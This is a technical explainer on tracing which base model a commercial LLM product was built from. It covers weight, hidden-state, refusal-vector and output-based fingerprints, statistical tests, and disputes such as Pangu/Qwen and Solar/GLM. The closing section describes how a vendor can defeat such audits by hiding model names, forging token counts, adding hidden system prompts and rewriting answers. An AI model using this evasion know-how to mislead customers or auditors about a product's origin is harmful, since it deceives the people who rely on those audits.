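The quickest check is to compare the model's number of layers, hidden state width and vocabulary size with those of a candidate base model. A match is weak evidence of descent. Solar Open, GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE come from three different companies, yet all have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, according to Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. A mismatch doesn't rule out descent, because a developer can add or remove layers. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B followed by its last 24. Zhang and Goldstein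 (2025) recovered this arrangement from the weights alone in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*.

An investigator with the tokenizer files can compare two vocabularies entry by entry instead of inferring them from token counts. A match still usually identifies only a model family.

The most decisive check is to look for identical *tensors*, the named arrays of numbers that make up a weights file. If Clausewright's maker trained only a separate adapter, every tensor in the backbone should exactly equal the corresponding one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Two independently trained matrices with millions of entries will not coincide by chance, so one exact match of a large matrix shows a common source. If the tensors match one release and no other, the investigator has identified the exact checkpoint, which is rarely possible without seeing any weights. Quantization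 breaks exact matches, but the investigator can quantize each candidate in the same way and compare again.

Some weights may stay unchanged even when the maker trains the whole model. Sionic AI compared the *LayerNorm* weights, which rescale the hidden state inside each layer, in GLM-4.5-Air and its fine-tune INTELLECT-3. Fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of these values in the first three layers, but fewer than 10% from layer 13 onward. Small updates were probably lost to rounding, because the models store numbers in bfloat16, which has only 128 values from 0.5 up to 1. With so few possible values, unrelated models also share some by chance, so the investigator has to compare the share of identical values with the share for unrelated models.

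### HuRef: comparing weights that have changed

After heavier training, an investigator has to measure how similar the weights are instead. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues start with the cosine similarity between two models' weights, which usually stays high between a base model and its derivatives. When they fine-tuned a model while also pushing this similarity down, its performance quickly deteriorated.

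But anyone can change the cosine without changing the model's behaviour, by renumbering its internal units. A simple feed-forward block computes Y = σ(XW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where X is the input, the Ws and bs are weights, and σ acts on each number separately. Let P be a matrix that reorders the units between W₁ and W₂. Then

σ(XW₁P + b₁P)PᵀW₂ + b₂ = σ(XW₁ + b₁)PPᵀW₂ + b₂ = Y,

because PPᵀ cancels out. The output is the same, but the rearranged matrices no longer line up with the originals. Attention layers allow similar changes. In the basic design, they use two of their matrices, W_Q and W_K, only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ, so multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix C and W_Kᵀ by C⁻¹ has no effect.

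HuRef therefore compares products in which such changes cancel. One of its three *invariant terms* is

M = E W_Q W_Kᵀ Eᵀ,

where E holds the *embeddings* of selected tokens, the lists of numbers that represent those tokens when they enter the model. The other two terms use the remaining attention matrices and the feed-forward matrices in the same way. The final score is the cosine between two models' invariant terms.

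Zhang and Goldstein measured 99.2% accuracy for HuRef on LeaFBench. With the threshold set to wrongly accept 1% of unrelated pairs, HuRef detected 94.3% of related ones. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), an adapted version of HuRef separated all 29 pairs of models.

Zhang and Goldstein's own test made no errors on LeaFBench. It takes the embeddings of tokens that both models have, finds the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's, and measures how closely this rotation resembles a plain reordering. If the hidden state has n numbers and the resemblance is c, the probability of so close a match between unrelated models is roughly

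p ≈ n! × exp(−c²/2).

The factor n! corrects for trying every possible order. To see whether a new tokenizer would make the test fail, the two researchers discarded the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained the model with another vocabulary. After 1.64 billion tokens of training, c was 94.5 and the match was not significant. After 12 billion tokens, c was 326 and p was about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

Another experiment tested whether shared training data could produce a false match. It used four small models, one for each combination of two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched even when trained on different data, while sharing only the data did not produce a match. So a match can't be explained by shared training data, though it could mean that two models shared only their random starting weights.

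### REEF: comparing what the layers compute

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare hidden states instead of weights. They run both models on the same m texts and record each model's hidden states at one layer in a table, X for the suspect and Y for the candidate, with one row per text. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then show how similar each model finds every pair of texts. The score, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), is

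CKA = tr(KHLH) / √[tr(KHKH) × tr(LHLH)],

where H subtracts averages and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. A score of 1 means that both models arrange the texts in the same pattern. The hidden states can have different widths, and renumbering the units changes nothing, since XP(XP)ᵀ = XXᵀ.

With 200 statements from the TruthfulQA dataset, the average score at layer 18 was 0.997 for derivatives of Llama 2 7B and 0.222 for unrelated models. The table compares REEF with HuRef on six of the derivatives.

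| Derivative of Llama 2 7B | Further training | HuRef | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 370 million tokens | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| WizardMath 7B | 1.8 billion tokens | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 7B | 13 billion tokens | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion tokens | 0.255 | 0.995 |
| Llemma 7B | 700 billion tokens | 0.226 | 0.996 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | Pruned, then trained further | 0.351 | 0.968 |

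REEF appears far more durable. For example, it links Code Llama to Llama 2 7B, which ProFLingo's planted answers failed to do. But high scores for derivatives are useful only if unrelated models score low, and later work casts doubt on whether they do.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, computed CKA between two tables of independent random numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, and got a score of 0.976. With so few rows and so many columns, each row resembles only itself, so both tables have the same pattern of similarity between rows. A standard correction reduced the score to 0.001.

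Real models remained similar even after the correction. REEF treats models as unrelated if they score below 0.5, but seven pretrained models, none of which was derived from another, scored between 0.61 and 0.80 when compared in pairs. When Tang and colleagues gave the same architectures random weights, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46, which suggests that training makes models more alike. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored slightly higher with Qwen2.5-7B-Base (0.685) than with its own Instruct version (0.674).

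The two papers tested different sets of models, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, Tang and colleagues' results cast doubt on one of REEF's reported successes. FuseLLM started as Llama 2 7B and was then trained on the outputs of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. REEF scored OpenLLaMA at 0.67 and MPT at 0.62, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues count both as correct identifications. But FuseLLM has no weights from either model, and unrelated models can score just as high.

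### Newer fingerprints

SeedPrints traces a model to the random numbers its weights started from. Like Zhang and Goldstein's test, it reports a probability instead of a similarity score. According to Zhang and Goldstein's comparison of methods, it works when the models have different widths but not when they have different tokenizers, and it requires running the models.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) give each model 250 short factual prompts and record the 20 tokens it ranks highest as the next word. For each prompt, they divide the number of tokens that appear on both models' lists by the number that appear on at least one, and average the results. They can also read such a list from a late hidden state, before the model finishes its calculation. The table shows results for 32 open-weight models, using late hidden states. The corrected score subtracts the overlap between lists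 for different prompts.

| Relationship | Average overlap | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tune and its documented base | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same lineage group, different size | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Shared data thus made models at least as similar as descent did, and tests on answers could also confuse the two. However, the top two rows contain only three pairs each, and all three fine-tunes are heavily trained DeepSeek-R1 distillations. Qwen2.5-32B and its Instruct version overlapped by 0.81.

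TokenPrint ranked the true base first for one of the five R1 distillations tested and second for the other four. When Wu and colleagues removed the true base from the list of candidates, a related model from the same developer ranked first every time.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the way a model represents requests that it should refuse. At each layer, they average the hidden states for harmful prompts, μₕ, and for harmless ones, μₛ. The layer's *refusal vector* is

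r = (μₕ − μₛ) / ‖μₕ − μₛ‖,

where dividing by the length leaves only the direction. They average these vectors over the middle layers and compare models by cosine.

Comparing models' refusal vectors by cosine similarity matched all 76 derivatives tested to the correct one of six families. HuRef and REEF also made no errors on a smaller set of 48, so the test was too easy to show which method is best. Pruning severely weakened the fingerprint. A pruned derivative of Llama 3.1 8B had a similarity of only 0.29 to 0.34 with other derivatives of the same model. Removing a model's safety training lowered the similarity to about 0.5, still well above the scores for unrelated models, which stayed under 0.1. Reordering the hidden state's units would also disrupt the match, because cosine similarity compares the vectors position by position.

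The methods need different parts of the product:

| Method | What the investigator needs from the product | Must the model run? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tensor match | Any large tensor | No |
| HuRef | Embeddings, and attention and feed-forward matrices from the last two layers | No |
| Zhang and Goldstein's test | Embeddings, or another matrix if these are unclear | No |
| REEF | Hidden states from one layer | Yes |
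| SeedPrints | Responses to chosen inputs, with the same tokenizer as the candidate | Yes |
| TokenPrint | Late hidden states, or the top tokens in the output | Yes |
| Refusal vectors | Hidden states from the middle layers | Yes |

If Clausewright's maker kept the last few layers on its server, HuRef in its usual form would not work, but REEF could still use an earlier layer. TokenPrint is the only one of these methods that might work through an endpoint. Using just the top five output tokens, it ranked a pair of models from one lineage group above a pair from different groups 87% of the time. However, it needs to send raw text, and a chat service adds its own markers to the input.

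### Pangu Pro and Qwen

In July 2025, a group called HonestAGI said that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token, while Qwen2.5-14B uses all of them. A developer can convert a model like Qwen2.5-14B into a mixture of experts by copying its layers and training them further, which is called upcycling.

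*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) reduces each attention matrix to its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its numbers spread. Each of the four types of matrix then has a sequence of values, one per layer. After rescaling, the correlations between the two models' sequences were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four types, with an average of 0.927.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, which is evidence that Huawei reused code but not that it reused weights. Huawei said it strictly followed open-source licences (zhangxinyue, 2025).

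Pangu's score of 0.927 is unusual, but only slightly above the range for Qwen models compared with one another, which is 0.4 to 0.9. In Yoon and colleagues' comparison of 12 models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so even separately developed models tend to follow similar trends from layer to layer. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so a long sequence of layers provides less evidence than the same number of independent values would.

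Known derivatives, including a Qwen mixture-of-experts model made by upcycling, kept their base's pattern, which supports the accusation. The statistic was also 99.6% accurate on LeaFBench. Pangu's different tokenizer doesn't refute the claim, since a developer can retrain the embeddings, though Yoon and colleagues only guessed that Huawei had done so. The correlation was reason to examine the weights more closely, but it did not prove that Pangu was a derivative. Zhang and Goldstein later listed Pangu among models "of unclear origin".

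### Solar Open and GLM

The case against Solar Open, a model from the South Korean company Upstage, was much weaker. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, suggested that it derived from Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, KoreaTechDesk reports. Upstage was competing in a national project to develop independent models, which was about to eliminate one of its five teams. The company held a public verification meeting in Seoul. It also said it had reused open-source code from Hugging Face to make Solar easier to run, and had corrected the licence notice, according to Digital Today.

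Sionic AI then revised its analysis. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and often cluster around a common value, so almost any two lists of them have a high cosine similarity. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine of 0.987, although one rises as the other falls. The *Pearson correlation* subtracts each list's average before computing the cosine, and for these two lists it is −1.

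| Pair | Relationship | Cosine | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tune and base | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Microsoft's unrelated Phi model had a higher cosine similarity with GLM than Solar did, so the original figure was not evidence that Solar descended from GLM. If it had, layers in the same position should have been noticeably more similar than layers in different positions, but the average cosine similarities were 0.950 and 0.940, respectively.

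The revision removes the evidence against Solar but doesn't prove that Upstage trained it from scratch. The LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of the model, and Sionic AI concluded that they can't settle the question alone. A fine-tune like INTELLECT-3 would almost certainly have shown up in the correlation, but these figures don't show how much of the correlation would remain after much heavier training.

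## How often is the verdict right, and what makes it wrong?

The Solar Open dispute showed that a similarity score means little unless the investigator knows how unrelated models score. Even then, the chance that a matching candidate is the true base depends on how many candidates the investigator tried and how likely each was to be the base before the comparison.

### Agreement with unrelated models

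Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turn the comparison with unrelated models into a statistical test. They send the suspect and the candidate base the same short random prompts, avoiding ones such as "To be or not to" that most models would continue identically. They count how often the two answers begin with the same token, then repeat the comparison between the suspect and *control models*, which are known not to be the suspect's ancestors. The candidate passes if its agreement with the suspect is significantly higher than that of every control.

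Suppose Clausewright agrees with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 540. The standard test divides the difference between the two rates by its typical random error:

z = (0.60 − 0.54) / √(2 × 0.57 × 0.43 / 1,000) ≈ 2.7.

If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in Qwen's favour would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time (the *p-value*). Each extra control adds another chance of error, so the test uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and requires the k-th to be at most 0.05/(m − k + 1). With ten controls, the smallest must be at most 0.5% and the largest at most 5%. The closest control gives the largest p-value here, 0.3%, so all ten comparisons pass.

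Nikolić and colleagues search a list of bases by first finding which model, among all the candidates and controls, agrees most with the suspect. If it is a control, the test names no parent. If it is a candidate, it must agree with the suspect significantly more than every other model does, including the other candidates. The test can therefore fail to name a parent when the list contains close relatives. If Clausewright agreed equally often with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and its 1M version, the test would name neither, even though both matches would indicate the same family.

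The test used more than 600 models from Hugging Face in two collections, one built around ten pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion weights and the other around 57 smaller ones. In the table, precision is the share of named parents that were correct, and recall is the share of derivatives whose parent the test found.

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
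|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

More prompts found more parents but also produced more wrong answers. According to Nikolić and colleagues, this happens because a larger sample makes even weak similarities statistically significant, including some that don't come from descent. The correction limits only errors due to chance, so it can't help when two models are alike for another reason.

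Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included medical and coding models. Two coding models may agree more with each other than with any general model, so the controls should include models of the same kind, which for Clausewright would mean legal models built on other bases.

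The test is also sensitive to how each service formats its input. Zhang and colleagues ran it on their 770 pairs. With raw text for every model, it scored a related pair above an unrelated one 98.8% of the time, compared with 96.5% for STEMMA. When each model received its usual format, the rate fell to 55.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The 55.6% figure is more relevant to a chat service like Clausewright. The rate was 72.2% when the candidate bases were chat models.

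### What a positive result is worth

Suppose 20 bases are equally likely and one of them is the true one. A test detects the true base 95% of the time and wrongly flags each of the others 5% of the time. Running it on all 20 gives an average of 0.95 correct flags and 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 false ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged base is the true one is

(1/20 × 0.95) / (1/20 × 0.95 + 19/20 × 0.05) = 0.5.

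So a flagged base is the true one only half the time. The table shows how this probability changes with the number of candidates and the false-positive rate, assuming the test still detects the true base 95% of the time.

| Equally likely bases | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |

Other evidence can improve the odds by shortening the list of candidates. If token counts had left only five Qwen models, a flag from the original test would be right 83% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate. That rate would probably be higher, though, because the remaining candidates would be the ones most similar to the true base. A second test with the same error rates would raise the probability from 50% to 95%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Two tests that compare answers are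 likely to make mistakes about the same close relatives.

Zhang and colleagues warn against making an accusation based on a STEMMA score alone. They recommend checking the score against documentation, licences, development records and other technical evidence.

### A test based on the order of training

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs no controls because it relies on the random order of the base model's training data. Developers usually shuffle this data, and a model tends to memorise later examples slightly better than earlier ones. A derivative inherits this pattern. A model from a separate training run should not favour examples that came late in the base's random order.

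The tester samples training examples xᵢ, notes the position tᵢ of each in the training order, and calculates the rank correlation between tᵢ and

log μ(xᵢ) − log μ₀(xᵢ),

where μ(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspect gives to the example and μ₀(xᵢ) is the probability from an unrelated reference model. Subtracting the second term allows for the fact that some texts are easier to predict than others. If the suspect is independent of the base's training run, the correlation will be close to zero, and its distribution is known exactly. The p-value is therefore valid whatever the training data contains.

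The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the sample can be very large. With a million examples, the typical random error is about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten times the error.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two model series with public training data. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the Pythia models with weak results had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Continued pretraining did not remove the signal. After Pythia 6.9B had trained for 70,000 steps and then another 70,000, the order of the earlier examples was still detectable, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

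The test also found an apparent labelling error. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the data without duplicates. The model's probabilities showed no sign of that version's order, but they matched the order of the original data with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

Only someone who knows the training order can run the test. That order is public for Pythia and OLMo, but only Alibaba would know it for Qwen, so the test is of little use to a customer or attacker who wants to know what Clausewright was built on. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that an outsider could check the developer's claim.

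The test works best with log-probabilities, but the team also tried it with text alone. They gave OLMo 7B the beginnings of three million training examples and checked whether its next token matched the one in the example. With one try per example, the p-value was 0.00016, though they tested OLMo itself and not a derivative. They estimate that testing a commercial service would cost about $179 at GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 prices. Their calculation implies 56 million one-token requests, which a vendor would almost certainly notice.

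If the developer can't query the suspect, it can test text the suspect has already produced. The developer repeats the last part of its own training several times with the data in a new order, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. With 640 tokens written by an unmodified OLMo 2 7B checkpoint, the median p-value was about 0.001. In experiments with very small models, the method stopped working after the suspect was fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as the original training used.

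A low p-value shows that the suspect depends in some way on the base's training run. It doesn't prove that the suspect started from the base's weights, because a model trained on the base's answers, as in distillation, also depends on that run. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested fine-tuned and averaged models, so their results don't show whether distillation passes on enough of the pattern to detect.

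### How the methods compare on LeaFBench

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LeaFBench, a benchmark for comparing methods on the same set of models. It starts from seven open-weight models: Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and TinyLlama 1.1B. Each has at least seven derivatives, made by instruction tuning, other fine-tuning, adapters, quantization, merging or distillation. LeaFBench also runs models with different system prompts, sampling settings and retrieved documents, or with reworded questions and added noise. This gives 149 model instances, each of which is compared with 13 possible source models, for a total of 1,937 pairs.

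The table combines these results with later ones from Han and colleagues. It includes two methods not yet described: TRAP, which adds a computed string to a question so that the base will answer with a chosen number, and LLM DNA, which uses a trained classifier to compare models by their answers. The last column gives the share of related pairs each method found while wrongly accepting 1% of unrelated pairs.

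| Method | What it examines | Related pair scored above unrelated pair | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues' statistic | Weights | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Weights | 99.4% | 94.3% |
| REEF | Hidden states | 89.6% | 63.4% |
| SetPrint | Text | 77.6% | 40.3% |
| ZeroPrint | Text | 72.0% | 36.6% |
| Gao and colleagues' test | Text | 65.4% | 35.6% |
| LLM DNA | Text | 80.6% | 29.2% |
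| LLMmap | Text | 63.2% | 25.3% |
| TRAP | Text | 71.2% | 22.7% |

SetPrint found more of the related pairs than any other text-only method, but it still missed 60%. In the example with 20 equally likely bases, a base that SetPrint flagged would be the true one 68% of the time, but it would flag the true base only 40% of the time. The ZeroPrint figure comes from its developers, several of whom also built LeaFBench. When Han and colleagues ran ZeroPrint, it found 32.0% of the related pairs.

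Overall accuracy makes these methods look much better at finding related models than they are. Gao and colleagues' test was 89.2% accurate on LeaFBench but found only 35.6% of related pairs. Most pairs in the benchmark are unrelated, so a method can be accurate by labeling nearly every pair unrelated.

STEMMA's 87.8% is far higher than any text-only result in the table, but it comes from a different set of models. That set was not easier for the older methods, since LLMmap found only 10.2% of the related pairs in it, compared with 25.3% on LeaFBench. STEMMA therefore looks like a real advance, although the gap between its 87.8% and SetPrint's 40.3% doesn't measure how much better it is.

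All these detection rates also depend on a threshold chosen after the test, using the correct answers for the pairs being scored. An investigator has to choose the threshold beforehand. When Chen did this for token counts, the method went from a perfect result on the first pairs to finding two of the four related pairs in the next set.

### Which changes make a base hardest to recognise

Shao and colleagues also scored each kind of modification separately. The table shows how often a related pair scored above an unrelated one. The text-only column averages the results for LLMmap, TRAP, Gao and colleagues' test, and a simple comparison of answers.

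| Change to the base | Text-only methods | REEF | HuRef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 54.0% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 55.0% | 84.3% | 98.4% |
| Adapters | 56.7% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Merging | 59.9% | 93.6% | 98.5% |
| Quantization | 60.4% | 85.1% | 100% |
| Instruction tuning | 69.9% | 99.1% | 100% |

Distillation and fine-tuning left the text-only methods only slightly better than guessing. Adapters hurt them nearly as much, even though adapters usually leave the base model's weights unchanged. The methods did better when only the way a service ran the model changed. With different prompts, sampling settings or retrieved documents, the same average was between 66% and 70%.

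The result also depends on which version of the candidate model is tested. With the pretrained Qwen2.5-14B as the source, TRAP did no better than guessing, at 50.4%, but with the Instruct version it scored 88.9%. Shao and colleagues suggest that pretrained models give more varied answers, which makes their characteristic patterns harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to mismatched prompt formats, and their raw-text results support this. Either way, an investigator studying Clausewright should test it against both the pretrained and Instruct models.

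### Siblings and shared training data

Asking more questions makes chance errors rarer, but not errors caused by similarities between related projects. *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the German research centre CISPA, gives an example. The researchers tried TRAP and ProFLingo on 30 open models and two commercial ones, with three possible bases (Llama, Llama 2 and Mistral).

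Guanaco, a true derivative of Llama, gave the planted wrong answer to ProFLingo's Llama questions 14% of the time. Mistral v0.3 Instruct, which does not descend from Llama, gave it 20% of the time, so any threshold low enough to catch Guanaco would also wrongly flag Mistral. In Jin and colleagues' original tests, with questions made for Llama 2, no unrelated model scored above 4%. With TRAP, neither Guanaco nor Zephyr, a derivative of Mistral, gave any planted answers.

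Yang and colleagues compared these methods with their own method, PlugAE, which did much better. But PlugAE requires the developer to add a special token to the base model before releasing it, so it can't identify a product built on an existing Qwen or Llama release.

Pythia provides a clearer test of shared training data because its developer trained some models separately on nearly the same text. Kuditipudi and colleagues used Nikolić and colleagues' measure to compare several models with Pythia 1.4B. Two fine-tunes of Pythia 1.4B agreed with it on 82.1% and 77.1% of prompts. A separately trained Pythia model, whose data differed mainly in having duplicates removed, agreed on 79.8%. The highest figure for a model from another family was 64.5%. With models from those other families as controls, the test would have given a p-value of about 0.00001 for the separately trained model, wrongly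 indicating that it was related to Pythia 1.4B by descent.

The prompts in that experiment came from text that both Pythia models had trained on, which probably made the models agree more than they would on Nikolić and colleagues' random prompts. Still, a tester without the sibling as a control would have had no warning. Adding siblings to the controls reduces this risk, but Nikolić and colleagues note that controls trained on very similar data can raise the threshold so high that the test misses real derivatives.

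### When distillation points to the wrong model

Distillation can make a student model so unlike its base that a test misses the connection, or so like its teacher that the test wrongly identifies the teacher as the base.

LeaFBench measures the first error, missing the true base. HuRef, which compares weights, connected all the benchmark's distilled models to their listed bases, so these students had started from the bases' weights and learned new behaviour from another model. The text-only methods could hardly detect the connection. The benchmark doesn't show how often they would have made the second error, naming the teacher instead. Nemotron, the Llama derivative whose short answers Bruckner found closest to Qwen's, may be an example of that error.

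An investigator can sometimes distinguish a model's base from the teacher whose answers it was trained on by comparing how the model answers with how it splits text into tokens. Training on another model's answers doesn't replace the student's tokenizer. If Clausewright answered like Kimi but split text exactly like Qwen, the simplest explanation would be a Qwen base trained on Kimi's answers. When the teacher and the base share a tokenizer, token counts can't distinguish them.

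### Missing bases and multiple parents

In the 20-base example, the true base was always on the list. If there is a 50% chance that it isn't, the average number of correct flags falls from 0.95 to 0.475, while the average number of false flags rises slightly to 0.975. A flagged base is then the true one only 33% of the time.

Controls help only partly. If Clausewright agreed most with a control, Nikolić and colleagues' test would correctly name no parent. But if the list included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and none of the 14-billion-weight models, that smaller model could easily agree with Clausewright more than any control did. The test would then name it as the parent, getting the family right but the base wrong. LeaFBench doesn't measure this problem because it compares one source with one suspect at a time.

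A merged model can have several correct answers. Suppose a vendor combined two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B in equal parts. The product might agree equally often with both, so a test that requires a single clear winner would identify neither. Their common ancestor, Qwen2.5-14B, would still be a correct answer, and HuRef's results suggest that comparing weights would usually identify it. If the test did identify one of the fine-tunes, the answer would be correct but incomplete.

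Shao and colleagues describe a further complication, which arises when a product uses several models. Clausewright might send simple questions to one model and difficult contracts to another. An investigator who pooled all the answers would be testing a mixture, which would weaken each model's fingerprint. Even a correct match would identify only one of the models, and wouldn't show how much it contributed to the answers.

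## Can a vendor hide the base?

Most of the error rates so far come from derivatives whose makers were not trying to hide anything. Clausewright's vendor controls the endpoint, so it can remove evidence, falsify it, or train the model until it no longer behaves like its base. The first two take little effort, but they leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged.

### Removing names and admissions

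The easiest step is to remove the base's name from everything a customer can see. Changing an internal identifier like the one that revealed Composer 2's base takes almost no effort. The vendor would also have to rewrite error messages, because their wording can be specific to the company that hosts the model, and Xi uses them as supporting evidence.

The vendor can also publish false settings, such as an inflated context window. An investigator can check some of these by testing the product. They can also check an archived launch record to see whether the vendor later changed its claims, though this doesn't help if the claims were false at launch.

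A vendor can stop a model from naming its maker with little more than a hidden instruction. Ox Alpha's operator did this, and none of the public's roughly 300 attempts to get the model to identify itself drew a credible admission. After Zhipu AI released the same model as GLM-5.3-Flash, it readily said that it was GLM. Xi concludes that the silence was a policy of the service, which the operator could switch on or off, and not a property of the model. Even so, the token counts pointed to Zhipu AI within days of the launch.

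A vendor that shows users the model's reasoning has to remove signs of the base model from the reasoning as well as the replies. Parikh asked the suspicious DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint what instructions it had received. The replies named DeepSeek, but the reasoning included the line "You are a large language model, trained by Google" and a passage on whether the model could call itself Gemma. Models often invent instructions, so Parikh treats this as weak evidence.

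### Withholding or forging the numbers

A vendor can block the subspace and ellipse tests by withdrawing log-probabilities and logit bias, but customers lose features they use, for example, to measure how confident a model is in an answer. Token counts are harder to withdraw, because customers who pay by the token want to check their bills. Even if the vendor hides the counts, customers may be able to calculate them from their charges if the vendor publishes a price per token instead of charging a flat fee.

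Withholding counts can hide a model's base. Xi got no usable counts from Big Pickle, which had been anonymous for more than eight months by late August 2026, but one case isn't enough to show that the missing counts kept it hidden. Other tests, such as STEMMA, need no numbers.

A vendor can instead report false counts. When Xi's endpoint ran Kimi K2 under the label GLM-5.3 and reported the counts GLM-5.3 would have produced, the offset from GLM-5.3 was 0 on every text, so the count test accepted the false label. When the endpoint reported its true counts, the offset varied between −9 and −3, and the test rejected the label. The false counts were detectable only from the model's answers, which named Kimi and Moonshot. Xi's procedure raises an alarm when the counts match one company's model and the answers name another company.

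That alarm depended on the model naming itself. A vendor that forged the counts and also kept the model from naming itself, as Ox Alpha's operator did, would probably have avoided it, though Xi did not test the two together. Against such a vendor, an investigator would need evidence that is harder to suppress, such as the frequencies of one-word answers. Forging the counts also carries a legal risk if the vendor bills by them.

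The provider that served Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick made less effort to hide the base, and its endpoint reported Gemma's own token counts. On the day of Parikh's audit, four of ten calls that asked OpenRouter for Maverick without choosing a provider returned that endpoint's counts.

### Adding a system prompt

A hidden prompt can also change the tone and content of every answer, though the vendor's servers then have to process extra tokens. Parikh measured how much this hinders identification. Fourteen models answered up to 31 one-word questions with no system prompt, with "You are a helpful assistant.", and with an invented persona called Ava. Parikh then tested whether the scorer could identify each model from a list of 94, using profiles made without a system prompt.

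| Questions and answers per question | No system prompt | "Helpful assistant" | "Ava" persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, 2 answers each | 66% | 60% | 56% |
| 20 questions, 2 answers each | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 31 questions, 2 answers each | 98% | 89% | 86% |
| 31 questions, 4 answers each | 100% | 94% | 91% |

The prompts lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, but an investigator can recover most of the loss by asking for more answers. With 124 answers, the scorer did slightly better against the Ava persona than with 40 answers and no prompt. A single sentence is a mild disguise, though, and Parikh did not test the long prompts that many products use. In another study that Parikh cites, one sentence about tone lowered a score for detecting copied models from 0.978 to 0.547 when the answers were short and structured.

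Hidden prompts are a bigger problem for tests of whether two endpoints give the same answers. Parikh cites a study in which an added prompt made Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reject genuine copies 67% of the time. This matters less when searching for the base, because a fine-tuned derivative is likely to fail the test even without a hidden prompt.

Customers can often tell that a service has added text to their input, but they can't read it. A one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. The surplus was the same for every message Parikh sent. However, the billed count is only a lower limit on the amount of added text. Five other models, four of them from OpenAI, gave the current date even though it was not in the message and the bill showed no extra tokens. All these calls went through OpenRouter, so Parikh could not tell whether OpenRouter or the developer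 had added the text.

The audit also showed that added text does not usually disguise a model. Nineteen of 95 endpoints billed more input tokens than other endpoints advertised as the same model, but the scorer still matched 15 of the 19 to the advertised model.

### Blocking questions and rewriting answers

A vendor that knows which questions a test uses can refuse to answer them. Pasquini and colleagues tried a broader version of this defence against their own tool, LLMmap. They replaced any answer that named a model or company, or that contained a typical refusal phrase, with either a fixed sentence or an answer from another, randomly chosen model.

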